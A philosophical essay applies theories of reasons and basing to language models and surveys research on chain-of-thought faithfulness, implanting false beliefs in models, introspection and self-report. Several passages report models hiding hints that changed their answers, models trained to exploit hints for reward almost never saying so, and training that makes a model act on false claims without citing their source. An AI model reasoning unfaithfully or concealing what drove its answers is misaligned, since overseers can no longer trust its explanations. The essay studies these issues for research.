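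It matters whether the link is a premise. If it is, it is one of the model's reasons alongside the rash, and Ye's theory requires the model also to believe that the rash and the link together support the diagnosis. The experiment hasn't tested for that further belief. Repeating the experiment with that belief added would raise the same question again, as it did for Achilles and the tortoise.

One possible sign is whether the model cites the link as something it was told. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured this for false claims in general. They placed a claim between special tags at the start of the prompt and counted how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, acted on it without mentioning the tags or the prompt, even in its chain of thought. In one comparison, the original model went along with the claim in 30 per cent of its responses,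 but only 8 per cent of its responses did so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly reasoning from what it had been told.

They then trained the model on documents about many other false claims, putting each document's claim in the tags before it. On simple questions, the model acted on new claims without citing the prompt 65 per cent of the time after training on 100 claims, and 86 per cent of the time after training on 10,000. If the prompt says that New York is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, for example, such a model should plan a mountain holiday there without mentioning the prompt. But the model's belief in a new claim was weaker under challenge than a belief produced by training on documents about that claim.

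To reduce citing further, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning its source. They acknowledge that this could simply teach the model not to mention the tags, so they also looked at its activations for words such as "false" and "wrong". These were common when the original model processed a false claim but rare in the trained model, which is some evidence that the trained model no longer represented the claims as false.

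However, this research distinguishes borrowed claims from the model's own, and that distinction doesn't match the one between premises and background beliefs. Someone who infers that Socrates is mortal uses "all men are mortal" as a premise, although she has believed it for years and doesn't attribute it to anyone. Similarly, a model could make a claim about itchy elbows entirely its own and still use it as a premise. A background belief can also be attributed to a source, as when a trainee doctor says "according to the textbook" about a principle that only guides what she concludes from her patients' symptoms.

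The experimenter could also run the test with and without a chain of thought. If the interaction appeared only when the model could write the link down, the link would look more like a premise, since the model would apparently need it in the text along with the rash. But if the interaction also appeared in immediate answers, that wouldn't show the link was a background belief, because models can combine premises without writing anything.

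In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied when language models can combine two facts without writing out their reasoning. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the separate facts and could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they reasoned in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They could combine two invented facts without written reasoning if both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For instance, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

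An experimenter who trained a model separately on the link and on the patient's symptoms might therefore measure an interaction of zero even if the model had learned both. She can avoid this by putting the symptoms in the prompt, so that the model has to recall only the link. Balesni and colleagues also tried training a model's activations to represent the intermediate step (Hay, in the example) while it processed the question. This didn't help, so an experimenter who tries to install a link through the activations shouldn't assume that the model will use it.

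Timing doesn't separate premises from background beliefs either. A person may have believed a premise long before using it, and Ye allows a supporting belief to form after the causal chain has begun. Ye's distinction between triggering and structuring causes may well be correct, but we can't determine from rates of answers which kind of cause the link is.

### Weights as structuring causes

A language model already has what looks like a structuring cause, its weights. They stay fixed while the model reads about the patient, and they determine what effect the rash will have on the answer.

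Strictly speaking, the structuring cause is training. Training corresponds to the engineers in the computer mouse example, and the weights correspond to the way the engineers built the computer. But Ye also describes the supporting belief more loosely, as a backdrop that enables R to have its effect, and the weights fit this description.

A language model's step from a reason to an answer can fit Ye's account without a belief that the reason supports the answer. Ye points out that human hearts have survived evolution because they make blood circulate. Nobody had to believe anything about hearts for this to happen. Training could work similarly. Moving from "rash" to "drug reaction" helped the model predict medical text, so training strengthened whatever weights produced that move. This explains why the rash leads to the answer, the question Ye thinks other theories neglect.

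Ye's second condition excludes nothing if weights count as a supporting belief just because they lead from R to P. Even a model's tendency to repeat the last letter it read would then involve a belief that the letter supports the answer. This is a problem for anyone who defends her theory by saying that the strengthened weights *are* the model's belief that rashes support drug reactions. Crediting Marcus with an unconscious belief about his fraternity had the same problem.

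To avoid this, we can require the same stored connection to have other uses. A model that believes a rash is a sign of a drug reaction should also advise a doctor to ask about new medicines when a patient has a rash, and should assign a higher probability to a rash in somebody who has just started a new medicine. The smart oven and the bakery budget were tests of this sort. If altering some weights changed the diagnosis but none of these other answers, the structuring cause we had found would be more like the wiring of a computer mouse than a belief.

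### Can a computation be a reason?

Moore argues that nobody's belief can be based on brain processing, even when the brain is working normally. If he is right, one might think that a model's answers can't have a basis, since they come only from computation.

Moore gives four arguments for distinguishing reasons from brain processes. First, reasons stand in logical relations to beliefs and are about things, whereas the movement of sodium ions in a neuron is not about anything. Second, people can usually find out what their reasons are by reflecting, but they can't find the relevant neurons that way. Third, they can revise their reasons by thinking again, but they can't adjust their ions that way. Finally, philosophers agree that a belief isn't properly based on its cause when the cause is a coin toss, a tumour or a neuroscientist's interference. Moore thinks this is because none of these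 is a justifying reason, and that an ordinary brain process isn't one either.

The last argument would prove too much if it treated the brain as competing with the person's reasons, as a tumour does. Moore avoids this by allowing that a person's reasons may be *realized* in brain processes, meaning that her having those reasons physically consists in those processes. Her belief is then based on the reason and not on the neurons as such. Extended to models, this rules out saying that an answer is based on a pattern of activations, but the answer could still be based on the rash if the model's registering the rash is realized in that pattern.

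Moore adds that a reason must cause the belief *because of* how it bears on the belief. Seeing Sylvia causes the tea drinker to believe that his leg hurts, but only because seeing her startles him. The two-by-two test gives some evidence about whether a model meets this condition. If the rash affected the answer only because the word "rash" often appears near the words "drug reaction", then changing the model's view of what rashes show should make little difference to the rash's effect. That effect depends almost entirely on the model's view in Model 1 and not at all in Model 2.

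Moore's points about reflection and revision are harder to extend. He accepts that people have unconscious reasons, but only because they could in principle become aware of them. Model 1 could produce its interaction of 57 points without being able to find out that it had relied on the rash. On Moore's view, that might be enough to deny that the rash was its reason, but Ye's definition doesn't require this ability.

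## Could a model's explanation supply the supporting belief?

Someone who wants to know why a model diagnosed a drug reaction will usually ask it. Suppose it replies, "B, because of the rash." This reply states the explanatory belief, and it may also be related to the supporting belief that doxastic theories require.

### Three things a stated reason could do

Imagine a gardener who, unlike Leite's, is willing to say that tunnels are a sign of moles. When he explains that he believes in the moles "because of the tunnels", his reply could do at least three things:

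- *Reveal a supporting belief.* He has known for years what tunnels indicate, and his reply is evidence of this.
- *Express a new supporting belief.* He had noticed the tunnels but never connected them with moles, and he sees the connection only as he answers.
- *Make the tunnels his reason.* He believed in the moles without having any particular reason in mind, and from now on he rests his belief on the tunnels.

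A model's reply is weak evidence that it already had the supporting belief, because a sound medical argument is a likely continuation of the conversation whether or not it had that belief. Its statements about rashes when nobody has asked for a diagnosis would be better evidence. Even if the model did have the supporting belief, that belief might have played no part in the diagnosis, like Miss Not's belief about the fingerprints.

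A model might also form the supporting belief while writing the explanation. This would be too late for Ye, who requires the belief to be in place before R has finished producing the answer. But it could satisfy Korcz's doxastic route, if the model considers the rash *because* it has already answered B. A justification thought up afterwards could then give the diagnosis a basis it lacked at first, even if the rash had no influence on the diagnosis. Anyone who thinks a person's reasons must help explain her belief will count this against Korcz's theory.

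Leite holds that the gardener's sincere appeal to the tunnels can make them his *current* reason for believing in the moles, but it doesn't change how he first formed the belief. If he later learns that the tunnels are old drains, he has to reconsider the belief, even though the tunnels played no part in forming it.

A model's explanation most plausibly supplies the supporting belief when the belief being explained has no definite basis yet. Leite believes that his wife loves him and that she wouldn't lie to him about their relationship. Each belief supports the other, and he would give up either if he lost the other, so what he would give up doesn't show which rests on which. He thinks there may be no fact about which does until he has occasion to settle it. A model could be in a similar position if it answered B because the patient's whole history resembled many others. But if the professor's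 hint alone produced the answer, citing the rash is a rationalisation unless the rash comes to explain why the model goes on answering B.

### Sincerity in a speaker that can argue either side

Leite explains sincerity by the speaker's intentions and by how well her statements fit her wider view of what is true and what is a good reason for what. The second part is fairly easy to extend to a model. If a model calls the rash decisive in this case but dismisses such rashes in all others, its appeal to the rash isn't sincere.

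The first part is harder. A model asked for the best case that the patient has a drug reaction will write one, and it may argue just as confidently that she has measles if asked for that instead. A barrister can also argue either side, but we still believe her when she tells us sincerely what she thinks of her client, because we assume that she has an opinion that doesn't depend on who hired her. The worry is that a model might have no opinion apart from its instructions, so that asking for its honest view would only produce another case argued on request.

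Neta, in *Rationally Determinable Conditions*, gives a reason to doubt that behaviour alone could settle this. In the puzzle he uses, you win a prize if you intend today to drink a toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. You can't form the intention, because you know that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink. But a good method actor could get herself to act, think and feel, for a while, mostly as if she intended to. Neta concludes that being committed to something takes more than being disposed to behave as if you were. He points out that the actor's disposition to drop the role when the performance ends doesn't set her apart, since people with real intentions are also disposed to drop them in some circumstances. She differs from them because her dispositions come from pretending rather than from a commitment.

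A model that plays a helpful doctor might be like the actor, but the actor sets aside her own plans for the role. If the model has no other opinion about the rash to set aside, it's hard to see how it could be pretending. Even so, the absence of pretence wouldn't make it committed. Neta thinks a committed agent must represent her own states as fitting, and a model may have no such representation.

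Leite's account adds further signs that someone holds P for reason R. She will normally give up P, or hedge it, if she stops believing R. She will appeal to R in defending P and treat it as a good reason in other conversations. She also won't argue from P back to R. For example, if a model bases its diagnosis of a drug reaction on the patient's rash, and a user doubts that she had a rash, the model can't reply that she must have had one because she is having a drug reaction.

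The case for commitment in models is that they could do all of this within a conversation. Leite allows that a mechanic can defend his view about a fuel pump by tapping on something and saying "Listen to that", so the defense need not be eloquent. But a model might do these things for the wrong reason. If it gives up the rash as a reason whenever a user disagrees, it will look responsive when the objection is good. To rule this out, we would have to check whether it also gives up the rash when the user merely sounds annoyed.

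A model could commit itself to a reason during a conversation even if, as a critic may object, nobody can hold it to its word once the conversation ends. A man who forgets every conversation overnight can still argue in earnest at dinner. If his guests refute his reason, he owes them a better one before they leave, so he has made a commitment, though a short one.

A modest explanation raises a different difficulty. Leite imagines someone who, when asked for his reasons, says what they are "to the best of his knowledge". In many cases we would tell him to make up his mind. A model that writes "I think I relied on the rash, but I can't observe my own processing" may be admirably careful, but it is offering a hypothesis about itself rather than adopting a reason. It could instead write that it doesn't know what led it to B but is willing to rest the diagnosis on the rash. That reply is closer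 to what Leite has in mind, and it would also be more accurate if the hint had produced the answer.

### A chatbot under questioning

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, asks whether a model's explanations meet the philosopher Robert Brandom's standard. For Brandom, someone who asserts a claim commits herself to it. Others can hold her to the claim and to what follows from it, and she can lose her entitlement to it if it conflicts with something else she accepts. To give a reason is to change what one is committed or entitled to claim.

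In November 2025, Muhammad asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It preferred regulation, partly because AI companions can provide "genuine comfort". He then asked it to reconsider in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting". It accepted the concerns but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps instead of banning them. Finally, he stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. The model replied that this would contradict the benefits it had mentioned and make a ban easier to defend, but it never said its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that it described how to revise a view without revising its own.

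This is one exchange of three prompts, and the model's conditional answer in the last step has another explanation. A careful person who is asked to suppose that such studies exist will also answer conditionally, because she hasn't learned that they do. Muhammad says he objects to the model's avoiding the claim that would defeat its own, not to caution as such. But supposing that the studies exist doesn't commit anyone to the claim that they do.

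He has a better argument against the objection that people hedge too. A person belongs to a practice in which others can remind her of what she said and hold her to her revisions. He thinks that nothing binds the model in this way, and that its readers supply most of the continuity between its answers. Three prompts can't establish this, but his argument raises the question of how long a reason that a model has stated can keep affecting its answers.

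### Before the answer, after it and in a new session

A reason that a model writes in its chain of thought can help produce the answer, but one written after the answer can't have done so, although the rash itself may still have influenced the answer. We can infer much less from the order of a person's words, because she can think of the rash before she starts to speak.

An explanation written afterwards stays in the conversation, where it can affect later answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a reason that sustains a belief to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. We can hang a plant from one rope, add a second and then cut the first. Suppose the user writes that the professor has changed his mind, and asks for the diagnosis again. If the model still answers B, but would have changed its answer had someone deleted its explanation, then the explanation now sustains the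 model's belief, as the second rope holds up the plant.

The model could also repeat B just because it had said B before. It would then resemble Lizzy, an example in Sophie Keeling's *Believing for a Reason is (at Least) Nearly Self-Intimating* (2022). An argument once persuaded Lizzy that a theory of knowledge was false. She still rejects the theory but has forgotten the argument. Keeling thinks the argument is no longer her reason. If Lizzy has a reason now, it may be her memory that the theory is false.

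The table extends the theories to a model and shows when each counts an answer as based on the rash. In the last two columns, the hint alone produced the first answer, and the model then explained it by citing the rash.

| | Rash cited before the answer | First answer, from the hint alone | Later answers in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theories | If the rash helped produce the answer in the right way | No | If the rash now helps produce them in the right way |
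| Setiya | If the model believes that the rash supports B | If it already believed this | If it believes this by then |
| Leite | If the model sincerely infers B from the rash and this explains the answer | No | If its appeal to the rash was sincere and the resulting commitment helps explain them |
| Ye | If the rash helped produce the answer because of the supporting belief | No | If the rash now helps produce them because of the supporting belief |
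| Korcz | If the rash was an internal cause, or the supporting belief has the right origin | Only if a supporting belief with the right origin was already there | By either route, including a supporting belief formed while explaining |

On Tolliver's definition, the explanation matters only if it gives the model the supporting belief or changes how much the model would raise its estimate on learning about the rash.

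A new session without the earlier text uses the same weights, so a general belief that such rashes are a sign of drug reactions would survive. If the user supplies the patient's history again, Setiya's account can give the same verdict as before. But any commitment the model made about this patient is gone. Leite allows that a person can keep a reason through exhaustion or temporary amnesia, partly because she will acknowledge it when somebody reminds her. A user could paste the old explanation into the new session, but the model might accept a forged one just as readily, whereas a person can often protest that she never said that. Accepting the pasted text therefore looks more like adopting a reason than remembering one.

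Keeling contrasts Lizzy with Suki, who dislikes a politician for four reasons. When someone asks for them, Suki can list only three, but she remembers the fourth later that day. Keeling thinks it was one of her reasons all along. A model in a new session can't recall a reason from an earlier conversation this way. A person, or a program that saves notes from earlier conversations, has to supply it again.

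### Keeling on being able to name one's reasons

Keeling argues that if someone believes P for reason R, and has the relevant capacities, she must be *in a position* to form a justified true belief that R is her reason. Most adults have these capacities, which include critical reasoning and a grasp of the concepts of belief and reason. Infants and cats don't, so the claim doesn't apply to them. The believer need not have considered the matter already, as long as she could find out by a reliable method and nothing systematically and permanently prevents her from doing so.

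The argument has two steps. First, a person's reason for a belief makes the belief intelligible to her. Someone who expects rain because of grey clouds isn't surprised to find that she expects rain. Second, a reason can do this only if she is in a position to recognise it as her reason. If she merely guessed why she expects rain, even a correct guess would leave her almost as puzzled as before.

Keeling supports the first step with two examples of people who take themselves to have good evidence but don't seem to believe for that reason. Clara reads in the newspaper that the president is in town. She thinks this is a good reason to believe it, but she still doesn't. That afternoon she acquires a reliable sixth sense, which makes her believe it. When asked why she believes it, she has no answer. Oscar has obsessive-compulsive disorder and always believes that tables are dirty. One day his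 table is covered in crumbs. His medication has started to work early, so the crumbs help sustain his belief, but he still attributes it to his disorder.

Clara is a problem for Setiya, who would have to say that she holds her belief because of the newspaper. Oscar is meant to be a problem for anyone who thinks that a cause and a supporting belief are together enough for basing. But we could say that Oscar is getting better and doesn't know it yet, and that today he believes the table is dirty because of the crumbs. Ye can say this if Oscar's view about crumbs also makes the crumbs affect his belief.

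Keeling also draws an argument from Tyler Burge's account of critical reasoning. Responsible people check their reasons and give up beliefs that rest on bad ones, and to do this they must be able to tell what their reasons are. This is a good reason to want to know one's reasons. But a reason might still be a person's own even if she can't check it and is a less responsible believer as a result.

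One objection to Keeling's claim is that people often get their reasons wrong. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They tended to choose the pair on the right, but explained their choice by features such as its sheerness. Keeling replies that her claim allows for such mistaken explanations, which psychologists call confabulation. On her view, if R is someone's reason, they can find this out, but it doesn't follow that whatever they cite is their reason.

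She also thinks that confabulation is less common than it seems. A person may believe that a vase is valuable simply because it looks valuable, and if she says so, her explanation is partly right. In other cases, another factor may explain why a person has the reason she cites. Suppose Keeling's cat Fellini leaves her lap and she concludes from this that he dislikes her. She may do so only because she is generally suspicious, but his leaving is still her reason. Similarly, if the hint led the model to give weight to the rash, and the rash then led it to answer B, the model is right to cite the rash. Neither reply helps if the rash had no influence on the answer.

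*Inferring as a way of knowing* gives mistaken explanations a larger role. Koziolek thinks a person can infer a conclusion from a premise even when her belief in the premise deviantly causes her belief in the conclusion, provided that she thereby comes to believe, mistakenly, that the causation was rational. The lecturer whose fear of hot rooms makes her perspire might then count as inferring from the heat that she is perspiring, if she came to think that she had reasoned this way. But the heat did cause her belief, so the proposal does not extend to a model whose answer was not influenced by the rash.

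On Keeling's preferred account, a person finds out why she believes that it will rain by asking herself what good reasons there are to believe it, and gives those as her own. A model that used this method could be wrong about its reasons, because it would cite the rash whether the rash or the hint had produced its answer. If it thought a professor's opinion was no evidence, the method would never lead it to the hint. Keeling says that the method fits best with theories that require a supporting belief, but that her main claim doesn't depend on it.

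### Neta's dog and the wedding

Neta goes further and makes a kind of self-awareness part of basing itself. In an example from Neta's *Basing is Conjuring*, So-Hyun sees a hairless dog, recalls that Chinese Crested dogs look like that, and concludes that it is one. A brilliant statistician who can read minds then assures her that her evidence doesn't support this conclusion. She has no new reason to doubt the evidence, and no evidence that the dog is another breed, but she is now less justified in her belief. Neta calls this "side defeat". Like Ye's example of the drugged coffee, this example seems to show that So-Hyun had taken her evidence to support her conclusion.

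But Neta argues that a supporting belief can't fully explain side defeat. Suppose So-Hyun reads convincing research showing that people with accurate beliefs about what a piece of evidence supports usually aren't moved by it. She may still be sure that her evidence supports her conclusion, but she now has reason to doubt that her belief responds to that evidence. Neta thinks this reason for doubt also undermines her justification. A defender of Ye could reply that it undermines only her belief that she is justified.

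Neta (2019) argues in *The Basing Relation* that basing a belief on a reason R involves exercising a disposition to respond to R. The response counts as an exercise of that disposition because the person represents it as her own and as justifying. This requires more than a supporting belief, since a model would have to represent its own step from the rash to the diagnosis as well as the connection between rashes and drug reactions.

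In the earlier *Basing is Conjuring*, Neta holds that R explains a person's belief *in virtue of* the person's representing R as explaining it in a way that justifies it. He compares this to an official who makes two people married by saying "I hereby pronounce you husband and wife". But the official can't make it true that the couple met in Paris by saying so, and a model likewise can't change what produced an earlier answer by saying "B, because of the rash". At most, on Neta's view, saying this could make the rash explain the model's later answers, and only if the words expressed or produced the right representation of the model itself.

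Neta also allows that people can have reasons they can't name. Someone might be angry with a neighbour for reasons she can't name. They would still be her reasons because some part of her treats them as justifying her anger. So a model's inability to name its reason wouldn't by itself show that it had none.

### A model that cannot name the hint

Suppose the hint alone produced answer B, and the model can't identify it as the cause however we ask. If we suggested the hint, the leading question might itself get the model to agree that the professor influenced it. Keeling doesn't accept a lucky guess as knowledge of one's reasons, so the model's agreement would show such knowledge only if it depended on whether the hint had made a difference.

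Keeling's claim leaves three possibilities. One is that the model lacks the relevant capacities, so the claim doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to a cat. This is hard to combine with the view that the model's explanations establish its reasons, since Leite thinks that only someone who can evaluate reasons and take on commitments can establish their reasons by explaining them. The relevant capacities also shouldn't include the ability to identify one's reasons, because that would make Keeling's claim trivial.

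Or perhaps the model has the capacities, but the hint was only a cause of its answer and not its *reason*. This is plausible if the model was just repeating the letter B. The position of the stockings was a cause of the same kind, since nobody thinks that stockings on the right are better made. But if we say this about every influence that a model can't name, a model will have fewer bad reasons the less it can report about itself. We could still criticise its answer for not resting on a good reason, but not for resting on a bad one.

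The last possibility is that Keeling is wrong, and a capable believer can have a reason that she is permanently unable to identify. Suppose the model gives a professor's opinion more weight than a student's, but ignores the professor's opinion if he withdraws it or turns out to be a professor of law. The model is then treating the opinion as evidence, and it seems artificial to deny that the opinion was its reason just because the model can't identify it. Keeling could answer that the diagnosis is still unintelligible to the model, as Clara's belief is to her. But the model's use of the opinion suggests that it is weighing evidence, and nothing about Clara's sixth sense suggests that she is.

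## What experiments show about models' explanations of their answers

To check someone's explanation of a choice, we need to know independently what influenced it. The simplest way is to introduce the influence ourselves, as Nisbett and Wilson did in the 1977 stockings experiment that Keeling discusses. People tended to pick the right-hand pair but said they chose it for its sheerness.

This experiment tests the explanatory belief. Someone who says she chose a pair of stockings because it was sheerer is wrong about herself if its position caused her choice. But she may well believe that sheer stockings are better made, and nothing in the experiment suggests otherwise. Someone's false account of why she holds a belief doesn't show that she lacks the supporting belief.

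She is also wrong about the stockings, since the pairs were identical and none was sheerer than the others, whereas the patient in the earlier example does have a rash. Position may have influenced people's choices by making the right-hand pair *look* sheerer, perhaps because they examined it last. If so, they were right to cite the sheerness they thought they saw, and were unaware only of what made them see it. Experiments on models often leave the same doubt, because they show that something changed an answer without showing how.

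### Hints that models leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts. Some prompts had a positional pattern in the correct answers to the example questions, and others had an authority figure who favoured one answer. These features swayed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought.

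Researchers at Anthropic tested two newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

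Young tested 12 models whose weights are publicly available, on 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. He counted a hint as influencing a model if the model switched to the suggested answer. The five hints that added text to the prompt caused 10,276 such switches. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint or at most mentioned it.

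By this standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to the models' size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Anthropic had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and his judge may have applied a broader standard. These rates therefore depend on the hint and the judge as well as the model.

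Young also used a second method. It counts a chain of thought as acknowledging the hint if it contains certain phrases, and otherwise leaves the decision to a panel of three models. The two methods gave these rates:

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
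| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods differ most on hints that give a professor's opinion. In its chain of thought, a model might report his opinion, say that it will work out the question independently, and then arrive at his answer. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but the judge might not. The judge's standard is closer to the explanatory belief, since a model can mention R without saying that it answered because of R. A model that says it is setting the professor's opinion aside is denying that it answered because of R. But this standard is difficult to apply consistently. Young reports that on hints of this kind,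 agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords, which appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. He takes this to suggest that models recognise a hint's influence internally and then suppress it. However, a keyword shows only that the model mentioned the hint, not that it recognised the hint's influence. A model that gives a short final answer may also just be stating what supports its conclusion, as Leite thinks people usually do when asked for their reasons.

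### What an omission leaves open

The hint studies measure whether a model mentions the hint, but not whether the reasons it gives influenced its answer. Even if the professor's hint changed a diagnosis, the rash may also have been necessary for it, and "B, because of the rash" would then be incomplete but not false. An experimenter could check this by keeping the hint and deleting the mention of the rash.

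Young's study also excludes every case in which the model would have chosen the suggested answer anyway. This is a reasonable way to make sure that the hint made a difference, but it leaves out answers for which the model had two sufficient reasons. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers which suggests that models may acknowledge hints at a very different rate in such cases. They gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. Perhaps a hint that conflicts with the model's own working is harder to ignore. If so, models will most often fail to mention hints that agree with their other reasons, as the professor's hint agrees with the rash.

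None of these rates measures whether a model believes that the reasons it gives are good. A model that has switched to a wrong answer usually has to find some argument for it. To check whether the model stands by that argument, an experimenter could ask it, in a new session without the hint, whether the consideration it cited supports the answer. If the model says yes, it may well believe that its reason supports the answer, even though its explanation left out the hint. If it says no, the hint probably influenced its argument as well as its answer.

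*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but defends it differently each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked if one river is longer than another, then yes again to the reversed question, using different measurements each time. In the study, models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

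This kind of inconsistency is relevant to whether a model believes that its reasons support its answer. If a model treats a set of measurements as decisive only when they favour "yes", it seems to have no settled view of what they show, and by Leite's standard its appeal to them isn't sincere.

### How a model adds and how it says it adds

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the calculation inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation approximates the sum, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produce 95. But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

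If this explanation expresses a belief, the belief is partly false, because the model didn't carry a 1. The explanation is right that the last digit came from the 6 and the 9, and that both numbers mattered. It correctly identifies the facts the answer rests on, namely that the numbers were 36 and 59, but it is wrong about how the model got from those facts to 95.

The example gives no reason to doubt the supporting belief, because carrying the 1 is a good way to show that the sum is 95. Similarly, a woman who knows by heart that seven eights are 56 may explain the answer by adding eight seven times. She is right that the addition supports the answer, although she didn't reach it that way. The model presumably learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, and learned to add because getting sums right helped it predict text. Nothing in this training required its explanations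 to match its method of adding.

A person who knew only that the model could add would probably have guessed the same explanation. The model's report was therefore no better than an outsider's guess, and examining the model's internal workings gave a better explanation than either.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Models do better in some other experiments. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini new preferences and then asked about them. They invented 100 shoppers, each of whom chose between two options of a particular kind. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The shopper took the option with the higher score:

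score = *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + … + *w*₅*o*₅

Here *w*₁ is the weight of the first attribute and *o*₁ is how much of it the option has. As an example with just two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. On a scale from 0 to 1, one flat has 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area, so it scores 72 − 20 = 52. Another has 0.4 and 0.2, so it scores 32 − 8 = 24, and Macbeth chooses the first flat.

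The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each shopper but never showed them the weights. They then used the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models were using. They also asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, but did this in separate conversations, so the models couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their choices.

The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

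The extra training also helped when the models had to imagine the preferences of 100 new shoppers, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. So the models hadn't just learned to report weights the experimenters gave them.

The reports were more accurate than a common-sense guess, at least for the random weights. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the shoppers' choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. But an outsider who could watch the trained models choose would do much better, because the researchers estimated the actual weights from those choices. For the new shoppers, an outsider might also be able to guess the weights fairly well from common sense.

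These reports may express beliefs about Macbeth rather than explanatory beliefs, even though they are worded as descriptions of how heavily the model weighs something in a decision. If the model learned from Macbeth's choices that he cares a lot about high ceilings, it could use this both to choose a flat for him and to answer the question about weights. It would then have something close to a supporting belief, that a high ceiling is a reason for Macbeth to take a flat, without having any belief about itself.

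This result would fit Ye's theory, because the same belief might guide the model's choices and appear in its explanation. But a correlation can't establish that one belief does both. The researchers leave open whether the models introspected, since the training that produced the preferences might have separately produced a tendency to report them. To find out whether a belief about Macbeth guides the choices, they would have to change that belief and see whether the choices change too, as in the two-by-two test.

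### Does a model know itself better than others do?

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained some models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the first models' behaviour. Each of the first models predicted its own behaviour better than the other models predicted it, which seems to show that it had access to something they lacked.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026) summarises another explanation, from Song and colleagues. Models are generally better at predicting models that are similar to them, and a model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues found no advantage in self-prediction beyond this effect. Similarly, a woman might predict her twin sister's choices unusually well without knowing why either of them makes those choices. Lindsey thinks that a model does have special access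 to the concepts it has learned, but that these experiments don't show explicit awareness of its own processing.

Predicting an answer also differs from explaining it. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model might predict its answer by working it out. If the professor's hint is in the prompt, it will influence the prediction just as it would the answer. The model could then correctly predict that it will choose B even if it cannot identify what causes that choice.

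### Noticing a thought that somebody put there

Lindsey tests whether a model can detect a concept inserted into its activations. He records the activations that a word such as "dust" produces and subtracts the average for other words to get a pattern for that concept. He then tells the model that he may inject a thought, adds the pattern to its activations, and asks whether it detects an injected thought.

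Lindsey sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. This dependence must be internal, so the model can't infer its state from what it has already written. The model must also have registered the fact *about* its state before putting it into words, so an impulse to say "dust" isn't enough. He acknowledges that his evidence for the last condition is indirect.

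At the best injection strength and place, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injected thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the word. Anthropic's publicly released models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting concepts didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, so the injection wasn't simply making it agreeable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar task and grades detecting a thought separately from identifying it correctly.

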